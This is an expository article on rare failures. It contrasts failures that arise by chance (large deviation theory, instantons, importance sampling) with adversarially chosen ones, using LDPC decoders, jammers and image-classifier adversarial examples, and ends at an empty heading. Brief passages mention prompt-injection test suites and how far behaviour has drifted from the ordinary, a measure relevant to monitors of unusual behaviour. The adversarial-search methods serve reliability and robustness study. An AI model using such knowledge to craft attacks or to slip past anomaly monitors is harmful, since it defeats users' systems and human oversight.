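# Least-Unlikely Failures and Adversarially Chosen Failures in AI Systems

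## How a rare failure comes about by chance and by choice

An AI system that works almost every time can still fail because ordinary variation produces an input it mishandles, or because someone looks for such an input and supplies it. Failures that arise by chance are covered by large deviation theory, a branch of probability that mathematicians developed in the 1960s and 1970s and that physicists and engineers now apply to rogue waves, heat waves and turbulence. Deliberate failures are studied in computer security and, within machine learning, in work on adversarial robustness, where researchers ask how little an attacker has to change to make a system fail. Researchers in both fields search a set of bad outcomes for the one that minimizes some quantity. They do not always minimize the same quantity, and even when they do, the failure that minimizes it need not be the one that happens most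 often.

Both kinds of failure occur in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by using tools), lists 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, including destructive shell commands and material that an agent published without being told to. Tests that use only attacks miss these failures. InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, plants an attacker's instruction in every one of its 1,054 basic cases. Testing only against random faults is an equally easy mistake to make. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will behave, warns that a safeguard that withstands random corruption may still fail against an adversary who adapts to it.

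### The cost of a rare outcome

Let x stand for whatever varies, whether an input, a series of disturbances or an output. The failure set, A, contains every x that counts as a failure. The reference distribution, P, gives the probability of each x when nobody is choosing it. For an image classifier, P might describe the noise in a camera sensor, and for a chatbot, it might describe the prompts people ordinarily type. Somebody has to decide what P is, and whether a failure is rare or common depends on that decision.

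Large deviation theory applies when probabilities take the form

P(x) ≈ exp(−I(x)/ε)

This is the large deviation principle. The number ε measures the strength of the noise. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, lists some of its physical meanings: a temperature, the inverse of a system's volume, and the inverse of its number of particles. The rate function I is zero for typical outcomes and grows as outcomes become less likely. For a Gaussian variable (the bell curve) with variance ε, it equals a²/2 for a deviation of size a. The sign ≈ means only that ε log P(x) approaches −I(x) as ε goes to zero, so two probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand can still count as equal.

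An outcome's probability scales roughly as exp(−I/ε), where I is the rate function's value at that outcome, so modest differences in I produce large differences in probability. An outcome with I = 1 is about 150 times as likely as one with I = 1.5 when ε = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when ε = 0.05.

The same effect decides how a whole set of failures behaves. Cut the failure set into N small cells and let I_min be the cost of the cheapest. The probability of failure is then roughly a sum of N exponentials. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, exp(−I_min/ε), and at most N times that. Taking logarithms and multiplying by ε gives

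−I_min ≤ ε log P(A) ≤ −I_min + ε log N

As the noise weakens, ε log N vanishes and the two bounds converge to −I_min. This result, Laplace's principle, explains why one member of the failure set can represent the whole set in the limit. Other failures remain possible, but each less likely one contributes a share that shrinks exponentially. The number of ways to fail enters only through ε log N, so it can still matter a great deal when the noise is not yet weak.

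*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the rigorous version, in which one bound uses the lowest value of the rate function in the interior of A and the other uses its lowest value in A and its boundary. Guyader and Touchette (2020), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, treat the difference between the bounds as a technicality that doesn't matter in physical or numerical work.

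Physicists call the least unlikely member of the failure set the instanton. Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems*, explain it with a weather model whose parameters are random. One could estimate how often the model produces an extreme temperature by running it a huge number of times with random parameters, or by solving an optimization problem for the most likely set of parameters that gives such a temperature. If the parameters are independent standard Gaussian variables, the negative log of their probability density is, up to a constant, half the squared length of the parameter vector, so the instanton is the point of the failure set closest to the origin.

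Civil engineers arrived at the same method independently. In their first-order reliability method, the nearest failure point is the "design point", its distance from the origin is β, and the estimated probability of failure is Φ(−β), the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −β. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies the method to slopes whose soil varies from place to place. Three versions of the calculation gave β between 1.13 and 1.24 and failure probabilities between 0.107 and 0.130, all inside the interval from random simulation. This is an easy test because failures this frequent are hardly rare, but it shows that a single point can give an estimate that would otherwise take thousands of random samples.

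The distance alone gives the exponent, but calculating the probability also requires a prefactor, which accounts for the neighbourhood of the instanton. Schorlepp and colleagues compute it from the curvature of the failure boundary. More failures lie at nearly the same distance from the origin when the boundary bends towards the origin on either side of the instanton, and fewer when it bends away. For a flat boundary at distance 5 and unit noise, their formula gives 2.97 × 10⁻⁷, against an exact value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

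In large deviation theory, an event's rate measures how unlikely it is. If each input x produces an output h(x), then the rate of an output is the lowest rate among the inputs that produce it. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008), a long review of the theory, derives this "contraction principle" from Laplace's argument. The principle lets us treat a rare output and the rare input behind it as one event.

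Some failures take time to build up. A drone drifts off course through a hundred small gusts, none of them remarkable. Here x is a whole path φ, and the cost is the Freidlin-Wentzell action, named after the two mathematicians who introduced it:

P(path stays close to φ) ≈ exp(−S(φ)/ε), with S(φ) = ½ ∫ |σ⁻¹(φ̇ − b(φ))|² dt

The term b(φ) is the velocity the system would have without noise, φ̇ is its actual velocity, and σ describes how strongly noise acts in each direction. At every moment the noise has to supply the difference between the two velocities. The action adds up the squares of these pushes, so it is zero for a path that follows the natural motion and grows the harder the noise has to push against that motion. Yan gives an equivalent definition, based on the smallest noise that would produce a given path, which also covers noise that acts in only some directions. Under this definition,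 the instanton is the gentlest sequence of pushes that ends in failure, which is also what a control engineer looks for when computing a worst-case disturbance.

A lake model in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (Nolting and Abbott, 2015) illustrates what the action captures. The lake has two stable states, clear water with little phosphorus and murky water with a lot. The paper pictures the lake's state as a ball that random knocks push around a landscape with two valleys. The clear lake recovers faster from a small knock, so the standard stability test ranks it as more stable. But the ridge between the valleys is 0.036 above the clear state and 0.047 above the murky one, and in simulation the lake spent more of its time murky. Fast recovery from small knocks was a poor guide to how often a rare run of them would tip the lake into its other state.

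### How it happened, given that it happened

In 1931 Erwin Schrödinger asked essentially the same question about paths. If somebody observes a system at the start and end of an interval, and what they observe is very unlikely, what is the least unlikely thing that could have happened in between? *A Cost / Speed / Reliability Trade-off to Erasing* (2014) retells this and gives the modern answer, which is the process that departs least from the ordinary one while still matching both observations.

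The KL divergence, also called relative entropy, is a standard measure of how far a distribution Q departs from P. It is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over draws x from Q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if Q equals P, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P.

The Gibbs conditioning principle turns Schrödinger's idea into a theorem about averages. Suppose the average of many independent random quantities is improbably high. *Gibbs conditioning, atypical consensus and splitting Gibbs measures on random regular graphs* (2026) states that, as the number of quantities grows, their observed distribution approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution among those whose average is high enough.

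The chance of at least 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it happens anyway, the record will probably look like that of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, with the extra heads spread evenly over all the tosses, rather than 60 heads in a row followed by an ordinary mix of heads and tails. Among processes that average 80 percent heads, this biased coin diverges least from a fair one, with a relative entropy of 0.193 nats per toss.

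One gets from the fair coin to the biased one by exponential tilting. Give every outcome a score f(x), multiply its probability by exp(λf(x)), and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one:

Q(x) = exp(λf(x)) P(x) / Z

For the coin, a score of 1 for heads and a λ of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) turn odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 4 to 1. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, proves that the tilted distribution is the closest to P, in KL divergence, of all distributions with the same average score. Tilting therefore makes high scores common while changing P as little as possible. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply tilting to the text that a language model produces. They also point out a link with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings.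 Its objective also combines a reward with a KL penalty, and the distribution that maximizes average reward minus that penalty is a tilted one.

### An attacker with a cost of its own

An attacker chooses from the same set of failures but ignores the reference distribution. Cryptographers isolate this change with a "semi-malicious" adversary, who follows the prescribed protocol exactly but chooses its own random bits. That choice is the only difference from normal operation. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a scheme for privacy among cooperating AI agents, treats the AI model inside an agent as this kind of adversary. If every string of bits is equally easy to choose, a failure that would occur by chance with probability 10⁻³⁰ is as easy to cause as one with probability 10⁻³. *AgentCrypt* therefore counts any success rate below 100 percent as a failure.

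Most attackers face some constraint. Let c(x) be the size of the change, the number of queries or the hours of computing that the attacker needs to produce x. The attacker looks for the x in A with the lowest c(x). When noise is weak, chance failures happen near the x in A with the lowest I(x). When are these two points the same?

The likeliest failure and the attacker's choice coincide for every possible failure set only if the attacker's cost c rises whenever I does. Suppose a system fails only on two outcomes, x and y (or, if outcomes vary continuously, on a tiny ball around each), and x is likelier, so I(x) < I(y). Failures by chance will be mostly x. The attacker will pick y if c(y) < c(x) and may pick y if the costs are equal, so chance and the attacker are sure to agree only if c(x) < c(y). Since x and y were arbitrary, c must put all outcomes in the same order as I. Conversely, if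 c and I order all outcomes the same way, the same outcomes minimize both on every failure set.

This condition is demanding, but one important case meets it. With Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, I is half the squared length of the perturbation, so an attacker who looks for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that causes failure is solving the instanton problem.

The likeliest failure and the attacker's choice can differ when the attacker doesn't measure perturbations by Euclidean length. Researchers who attack image classifiers, for example, often limit the largest change to any single pixel instead. Suppose that an image has two pixels and that the system fails on the perturbations (3, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). Their Euclidean lengths are 3 and about 3.54, so if weak Gaussian noise affects both pixels equally, it is more likely to cause a failure near (3, 0). Their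 largest single-pixel changes are 3 and 2.5, so an attacker who minimizes that measure chooses (2.5, 2.5). The two failures can also differ when a sensor is noisier in one direction than another. The likeliest failure then leans towards the noisier direction, but an attacker who minimizes Euclidean length doesn't take the noise into account.

The two points may still coincide in a particular system even when the condition doesn't hold. If a system fails only in one small region, for example, both points must lie in that region. The condition matters when inferring one kind of failure from the other without already knowing the shape of the failure set.

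Many published attacks fix an attack budget, the limit on what the attacker may do, and look for the greatest damage within it. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) uses this kind of attack to reduce the computation needed to design reliable systems. It replaces many random perturbations of a data point with the single perturbation within a ball that most increases the violation of a requirement. This perturbation lies on the ball's surface because an attacker who does more damage by going further will use the whole budget. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that causes a failure stops at the edge of the failure set instead. Both attackers will find a failure if one exists within the budget, but they can find different ones when the budget is larger than necessary.

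A score at one fixed budget also doesn't show how close the nearest failure is. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that stays correct on 90 percent of inputs when no pixel changes by more than 4/255 of its range. This figure gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. The paper's audit therefore rates a failure as more severe the smaller the perturbation that causes it, so it comes closer to measuring the distance that determines the instanton.

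### What certainty costs in nats

So far the attacker has chosen a point. We can also think of an attacker, or a training process, as replacing P with another distribution Q under which failure is certain, and ask how far Q must be from P.

Let p = P(A), and let P(·|A) be the reference distribution conditioned on failure, that is, P restricted to the failure set and rescaled. Yu uses the fact that every Q confined to A satisfies

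D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P(·|A)) − log p

where D is the KL divergence. The identity takes one line to check: inside A, the conditional distribution is just P divided by p. Since a divergence is never negative, D(Q‖P) is at least −log p, and Q reaches that minimum when it equals the conditional distribution. An event with a probability of one in a million therefore costs 13.8 nats to make certain, and one in a billion costs 20.7. The price grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so it is surprisingly low for events that nobody would ever see by accident. It falls further for someone content with less than certainty. Making the one-in-a-million event happen half the time takes only 6.2 nats.

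The way to guarantee failure with the least divergence from P is therefore to draw failures with the same relative probabilities they have under P. An attacker who always sends the same input diverges more. Suppose that a million equally likely prompts make up a failure set with total probability one in a million. Drawing one of them at random each time gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, and always sending the same one gives 27.6. Where inputs vary continuously, a single fixed point has probability zero under P, so the divergence is infinite. These values don't limit what an attacker can do in practice, since typing a known prompt takes no effort however improbable it is. They measure how far behaviour has moved from the ordinary, which matters for a policy that training holds close to a reference model and for a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour.

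The conditional distribution is also useful for measuring p. Plain random sampling needs about 1/p draws to see one failure, and Guyader and Touchette give its relative error after N draws as roughly 1/√(Np). Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10 percent therefore takes a hundred million draws. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution Q under which failures are common, then weights each failure by P(x)/Q(x) to correct for the oversampling. The ideal Q is the conditional distribution, which gives an estimate with no random error, but writing it down requires already knowing p. Practitioners use tilted distributions instead, which are efficient if the failure set has a dominating point, roughly when the set and the rate function are both convex.

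If a system can fail in several separate regions, a sampler aimed at one may never visit the rest. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) therefore requires a mixture that covers every dominating point. Adversarial attacks are one way to find such regions. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) used them to steer the sampler and accurately estimated failure probabilities for classifiers of small images from the standard MNIST and CIFAR10 datasets. They acknowledge that the method depends on how good the attacks are and cannot handle images as large as those of ImageNet. The method works because, under Gaussian noise, the attacker's target and the sampler's target are close together, though how close depends on the strength of the noise.

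### A half-plane and a disc

An example system has two inputs, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the origin represents the noiseless input. The system fails everywhere beyond a straight line 5 units to the right of the origin, and also inside a disc of radius 0.001 that lies 3 units to the left.

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation picks the disc, which contains the instanton. On the Gaussian scale, half the squared distance is 3²/2 = 4.5 for the disc and 5²/2 = 12.5 for the half-plane. Random noise, however, lands in the half-plane about 50 times as often, even though it is further away. The half-plane has probability Φ(−5), about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The disc has probability of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is the density at distance 3 (exp(−4.5)/2π, or about 0.0018) multiplied by the disc's area (3.1 × 10⁻⁶).

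The factor of 50 is the ratio of two opposing effects, width and closeness. The disc is closer, which favours it by a factor of exp(12.5 − 4.5), or about 3,000. But it is so small that noise of the right strength nearly always misses it, and this difference in width favours the half-plane by a factor of about 150,000. The effect of width is the term ε log N from Laplace's argument, which is not yet negligible at this noise level.

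Now turn the noise down. The half-plane and the disc stay where they are, and only the standard deviation changes.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Probability of the half-plane | Probability of the disc | Share of failures in the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2% |
| 0.84 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 48% |
| 0.7 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | practically all |

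At half the original noise, about four billion failures occur in the disc for every one in the half-plane. The attacker's choice is unchanged. The nearest failure is also the most frequent only when the noise is weak enough, and how weak it must be depends on the sizes of the failure regions as well as their distances.

Random trials at unit noise would mislead a tester. Ten million trials would produce about three failures, all very probably in the half-plane, while a failure in the disc would occur only about once in 180 million trials. Repairing the half-plane would then remove 98 percent of accidental failures but make an attack no harder. Repairing the disc would barely change the accident rate, but an attacker would have to move the input a distance of 5 instead of 3 to cause a failure. Importance sampling can also mislead. At half the noise, sampling centred on the near edge of the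 half-plane would give a failure probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, an estimate that would look precise but be ten orders of magnitude too low.

Failures in the half-plane overshoot its boundary by only 0.19 on average, but they scatter along it around the instanton with the full standard deviation of the noise. In an input with thousands of dimensions, this scatter puts a typical failure far from the instanton, which is the nearest failure. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) shows that, in general, the overshoot is inversely proportional to the steepness of the rate function at the instanton.

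In physical systems too, the most likely single path to a rare event can matter less than a large number of slightly less likely ones. Yan cites the onset of turbulence in a fluid between two sliding plates, where the rare transition that researchers observe is not the instanton, and warns that at any finite noise, a mechanism whose individual paths are slightly less likely can dominate if it has far more of them. A physicist can reduce the noise until the instanton dominates. The prompts that people type to a chatbot have probabilities, so −log P(x) can measure how unlikely each one is, but they have no noise parameter ε that anyone could reduce. Comparing one likely failure with many less likely ones therefore requires counting or sampling.

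## Noise that defeats an error-correcting decoder

A communication link, unlike a chatbot, has a noise level that engineers can measure and reduce, so large deviation theory applies to it almost without adjustment. *Diagnosis of weaknesses in modern error correction codes* (Stepanov, Chernyak and colleagues, 2005) uses the theory to find the instanton, which is the weakest noise that makes a decoder fail. The method searches for the instanton of a given code and a decoder that only approximates the best possible one.

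### Parity checks and the error floor

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. In a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, the bits must satisfy a set of parity checks. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, a parity check requires the product of certain bits to be +1. "Low-density" means that each check involves only a few bits. A string of bits that satisfies every check is a codeword. The team's test case was the (155, 64, 20) code, also called the Tanner code, whose 155 bits carry a 64-bit message. It has 93 checks of five bits each, and every bit appears in three checks. Any two codewords differ in at least 20 places.

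An ideal decoder would compare the received signal with all 2⁶⁴ codewords and pick the most likely one. That is far too slow, so receivers use an iterative decoder. The sign of each received value gives a first guess at its bit, and the size gives the confidence in that guess. For each bit in a check, the decoder works out which value would satisfy the check, given its current guesses for the other four bits. The "min-sum" version gives this value the same confidence as the weakest of those four guesses. The decoder then adds up the evidence for each bit from its checks and from the received value, and repeats the process with the improved guesses. When it passes a bit's evidence back to a check, it leaves out whatever came from that check.

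This procedure would be exact if the network of bits and checks had no loops. Practical codes have loops, so evidence about a bit can travel around a loop and return to that bit, where the decoder counts it again as if it were new. The effect becomes visible at low noise. As the noise weakens, the error rate first drops steeply, in what engineers call the waterfall, and then much more slowly, in the region called the error floor.

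The error floor is often too low for direct simulation to reach. Stepanov and colleagues put the limit of direct simulation at an error rate of about 10⁻⁹, while the rates typically required are 10⁻¹² for optical links, 10⁻¹⁵ for hard drives and 10⁻²⁰ for storage in banks. Faster computers have lowered that limit only a little. A machine that decoded ten billion words a second would take about 300 years to produce a failure that happens once in 10²⁰ words.

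### Finding the nearest failure

Suppose the channel adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/s² to each bit, where s is the signal-to-noise ratio, so the noise strength ε is 1/s². For such noise, the instanton is the shortest noise vector φ that causes a failure, and the error rate falls roughly as exp(−s²|φ|²/2). Because the channel affects +1 and −1 symmetrically, the error rate is the same for every codeword, so one can assume the sender transmitted +1 in every position.

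The search picks a random direction in the 155-dimensional space of noise patterns and uses bisection to find the length at which a noise vector in that direction makes decoding fail. The downhill simplex method, a standard minimization routine also called "amoeba", then adjusts the direction to make that length as small as possible. The search uses no gradients and only needs to run the decoder and check whether decoding succeeds. Because the routine can get stuck in a local minimum, the researchers restarted it many times from random directions.

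For a decoder that runs four iterations, the shortest noise vector the search found has a squared length of 46²/210, or about 10.08, and is zero on all but 12 of the 155 bits. The search also found two vectors that are nearly as short, with squared lengths of 10.20 and 10.30. Ideal decoding would give 20, because the noise has to move 20 received values from +1 to 0 to make two codewords that differ in 20 places equally likely. The iterative decoder therefore loses about half of the exponent that the code makes available.

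### Whole numbers in the noise

The nonzero noise values turned out to be proportional to whole numbers, although the search did not require this. Unrolling the decoder's calculation into a tree explains why. The root is the bit that the decoder gets wrong. Each of its three checks passes on the weakest guess from the check's other bits, so the three checks add three bits to the calculation. Each new bit has two further checks, so the next levels add 6, 12 and 24 bits. After four iterations, the decoder's final decision is based on a sum of 1 + 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 = 46 entries, many of which are copies of the same bit.

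Let nᵢ be the number of times that bit i appears, and let hᵢ = 1 − φᵢ be its received value. The decoder is on the brink of error when Σ nᵢhᵢ = 0. The shortest noise vector that satisfies this condition, and its squared length, are

φⱼ = nⱼ (Σ nᵢ) / (Σ nᵢ²), l² = (Σ nᵢ)² / (Σ nᵢ²)

Here the counts add up to 46 and their squares to 210, which gives the value the search found. The formula also shows that the weakness comes from repeated bits. If the 46 entries were all different bits, the squared length would be 46. Loops in the code instead place them on 12 bits, so a little noise on one bit counts against the right answer several times.

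The same account fits the rival at 10.30, except that one copy of one bit enters with a minus sign. This lowers the total from 46 to 44, and 44²/188 is 10.30. The rival at 10.20 involves an exact tie between two messages and needs an extra equation.

On the unrolled tree, a pattern of bits can satisfy every check even though copies of the same bit disagree. Coding theorists call such a pattern a pseudo-codeword. In the simplest case, the instanton lies halfway between the transmitted codeword and a pseudo-codeword, just as an ideal decoder's nearest failure lies halfway between two real codewords. The agreement with the algebra is good evidence that the search found true local minima, but it doesn't prove that no shorter vector exists.

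### Why one instanton is not enough

At s² = 5, the exponential factors for the local minima at 10.20 and 10.30 are 73 and 57 percent of the factor for the shortest vector. Leaving aside the instanton's neighbourhood, the shortest vector would be a hundred times as likely as the next-shortest local minimum only at s² ≈ 73, where the error rate would be around 10⁻¹⁶⁰ and no real link operates. An estimate of the error rate therefore has to add up the contributions of many local minima, each multiplied by factors for the volume of failures around it and the number of equivalent copies elsewhere in the code.

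Stepanov and Chertkov (2006), in *Instanton analysis of Low-Density-Parity-Check codes in the error-floor regime*, ran the search 1,000 times on the Tanner code to map these minima. The search often found the shortest one, and the predicted slope matched direct simulation at the error rates simulation could reach. More iterations helped the decoder, but one noise pattern with a squared length of 12.45 still made it fail after 400 iterations. They found this pattern by first confining the noise to the 12 bits of the original instanton.

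The search had more difficulty with the 672-bit Margulis code. Some of its codewords differ in only 16 places, so there is a failure at a squared length of 16. With eight iterations, 100 random starts found no failure below 19. The search reached the nearer failures only when the researchers started it close to them. Like the small disc in the earlier example, these are failures that a jammer would choose but random noise seldom hits. At moderate noise, most of this code's errors come from more distant instantons with more volume around them, and the code performs better than its distance of 16 would suggest.

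### Using instantons to repair a code

Some channels flip bits instead of adding Gaussian noise, so the size of the noise is the number of flips. *Provably efficient instanton search algorithm for LP decoding of LDPC codes* (Chilappagari, Chertkov and Vasic, 2008) presents a search for small sets of flips that defeat a decoder based on linear programming. The search starts from a random set of flips that causes a failure. The decoder's wrong output is a pseudo-codeword, which is used to calculate a small set of flips that also causes a failure. The search repeats this step until the number of flips stops falling, then tries removing single flips. It ends when removing any one flip would let the decoder succeed, which takes at most twice as many steps as there were flips at the start.

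On the Tanner code, 2,000 runs of the algorithm found 155 different failures of five flips each. A separate bound proved that four flips are never enough to cause a failure. An ideal decoder would correct any nine flips. For codes in general, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the smallest failure, because a set from which no flip can be removed is not always the smallest set that causes one.

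All 155 failures occur on copies of one small structure, five bits connected so that getting all five wrong violates only three checks. Structures in which a decoder gets stuck are called trapping sets, and this one is a (5,3) trapping set. The number of bits in a trapping set is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Eliminating Trapping Sets in Low-Density Parity Check Codes* (2008) compares the (5,3) set, where three wrong bits are enough to trap a simple decoder, with a (4,4) set, which is smaller but traps the decoder only if all four bits start out wrong.

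Chilappagari, Chertkov and colleagues then built a new 155-bit code without the (5,3) structure (*Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes*, 2009). They placed the connections between bits and checks one at a time and rejected any that would create the structure. The smallest number of flips that could cause a failure rose from three to four for the simple decoder, and from five to six for the linear-programming decoder. Both improved because both had been vulnerable to the same structure. If the channel flips one bit in a thousand, each extra flip required makes a given failure about a thousand times less likely. *The ADMM penalized decoder for LDPC codes* (2014) also reports instantons on (5,3) trapping sets of the Tanner code, for a newer decoder based on a different optimization method.

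The same approach is now used for quantum computers, whose error-correcting codes also rely on iterative decoders. Pacenti, Raveendran and Vasić (2026), in *Trapping Sets of Detector Error Models*, listed 92 million small trapping sets in a code that should correct any five faults. They tested three decoders on every combination of up to four faults on these sets. All three failed on some combinations of four faults, and one failed on some combinations of three. For one decoder, RelayBP, adding up the probabilities of these failures reproduced the simulated error floor. For the other two, the sum was too low but within a factor of ten, so the list must be missing some of their failures.

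Other researchers sample rare failures instead of listing them. *Fail fast* (Beverland, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses a "splitting" method, which starts at a noise level where failures are common and lowers the noise in steps. At each step, a random walk among failing patterns is used to estimate how much the failure rate has dropped. *Rare Event Simulation of Quantum Error-Correcting Circuits* (2025) estimates failure rates below 10⁻²⁰ this way. Splitting accounts for volume as well as distance, but Beverland and colleagues warn that the walk may never cross from one group of failures to another.

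### A jammer with a third of the energy

For the Tanner code with four iterations at s² = 5, the exponential estimate of the error rate is exp(−10.08 × 5/2), or about 10⁻¹¹. The noise on each bit has variance 1/5, so the noise on a whole word has an energy (squared length) of about 155/5 = 31. A jammer who adds the instanton to an otherwise clean signal needs an energy of only about 10.

Ordinary noise carries three times the energy that the jammer needs, but it almost never causes an error because its energy is spread over 155 directions. The jammer puts all its energy into one direction, that of the instanton. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.45 along that direction, and failure requires a push of 3.17, about seven standard deviations.

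To do this reliably, the jammer has to know the transmitted bits as well as the code, because the noise must push each of the 12 values towards the wrong sign. A jammer who guesses the 12 signs at random gets them all right once in 4,096 attempts. With slightly more energy than the instanton's, this guessing would still make the decoder fail on a clean signal at a rate of at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, about twenty million times the rate from chance noise.

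*Quadratically Constrained Myopic Adversarial Channels* (Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues, 2018) recounts a result about a jammer who knows the code but can't see the transmitted codeword. If the sender privately randomizes the encoding and has more power than the jammer, the jammer reduces the channel's capacity no more than Gaussian noise of equal power would. But capacity is a limit that the best long codes can approach, so the result doesn't guarantee that a particular 155-bit code with an imperfect decoder will withstand the jammer as well as it withstands Gaussian noise.

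Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, write that targeted attacks on LDPC codes are almost entirely unexplored. Their attack exploits short loops and other weak structures in the code, and they measure robustness by the least power an attacker needs to cause a given distortion. Attacking systems that use neural networks to encode and decode took up to 14 to 16 times as much power as attacking conventional systems.

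Neural networks don't always do better, however. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) tested neural decoders for standard codes. On a 49-bit LDPC code, one of them failed on about one word in 50,000. Adding a small random perturbation raised this to one in 9,800, and an attack of the same size raised it to one in 26. The attacks transferred well to another neural decoder but only weakly to conventional iterative decoders. Part of the weakness therefore comes from what the neural decoders have learned, and removing trapping sets from the code might not fix it.

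On a Gaussian channel, the most likely noise that defeats the decoder is also the noise that takes a jammer the least energy to produce, because Gaussian noise becomes less likely as its energy increases. The two would differ under Laplacian noise, which produces large values more often and whose probability depends on the sum of the absolute values. Chance failures would then tend to concentrate the noise on fewer bits, while a jammer with limited energy would still do better to spread it out.

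## Image classifiers under random noise and under attack

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label such as "panda" to a picture. Like the decoder, it can face Gaussian noise, here in pixel values instead of received bits, or a disturbance that somebody has chosen. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the network labels it wrongly. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, yet the same network usually tolerates random noise many times larger.

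For a picture that the network labels correctly, the failure set contains every altered version that it labels wrongly. An attack measures the distance from the picture to this set, and a noise test measures the probability that random noise produces a version in the set. Both assume that the alterations leave the correct label unchanged. If the noise is equally strong in every pixel value, the instanton is again the point of the set nearest to the picture in Euclidean distance.

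### What a flat boundary predicts

Suppose that the failure set is everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the picture, as it would be for a linear classifier with two labels. Only the noise's component perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture across. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, this component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

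d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Engineers who use the first-order reliability method calculate the probability of failure from the distance to the nearest failure. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) do the reverse. They measure the error rate in noise and use it to predict the distance at which an attack should find an error.

If a linear classifier mislabels 1 percent of the noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away from the original picture. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values n, but the typical length of the noise grows with n, as σ√n. With three values, the typical length is 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph in CIFAR-10, it is 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

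Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already derived the factor √n in *Robustness of classifiers*. They pick a random direction and move the picture along it until the label changes. In n dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√n towards the nearest error, so the picture has to move roughly √n times as far as it would under attack. For the larger photographs they used from ImageNet, √n is about 400.

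Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can search any combination of m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one. With 1 percent of the directions, the factor is only 10, so a mostly random disturbance can still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it. For curved boundaries, they proved that the same factors hold, up to constants, if the curvature stays below a limit that shrinks in proportion to m/n. They tested the prediction on four networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of n, and the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. These tests support the result for a single random direction less directly, because the curvature condition is strictest there.

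### Noisy failures hardly resemble the nearest one

In the CIFAR-10 example, a noisy picture fails if the noise component towards the boundary exceeds 0.23. Among the pictures that fail, this component averages 0.27, while the full noise vector is about 5.54 long. The component therefore makes up only about 0.2 percent of the squared length, and the rest is noise in directions that don't affect whether the picture fails. An engineer looking at one of these pictures would get almost no idea of what made it fail. A typical noisy failure is about 5.5 away from the instanton, and the angle between their noise vectors is about 87 degrees. The noise vectors of two noisy failures are even closer to perpendicular.

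Ford and colleagues averaged many errors that noise of σ = 0.05 produced on one CIFAR-10 picture, which made the errors' shared component visible. Each error was about 2.8 away from the picture, but their average was only 0.33 away, because most of the sideways noise cancelled out. The nearest error that an attack found was 0.12 away. The error rate in this noise was about 1.7 percent, for which the formula predicts a distance of 0.11. The researchers also plotted the plane through the picture and two of the noisy errors, and in that plane the boundary does not come near the picture.

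With thousands of dimensions, failures gather around the instanton only when they are extremely rare. In the example, the sideways scatter shrinks to 0.23 only when σ falls to 0.0042, where the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. At any testable noise level, the instanton gives the right probability but a poor idea of what the failures look like.

### Measurements on real networks

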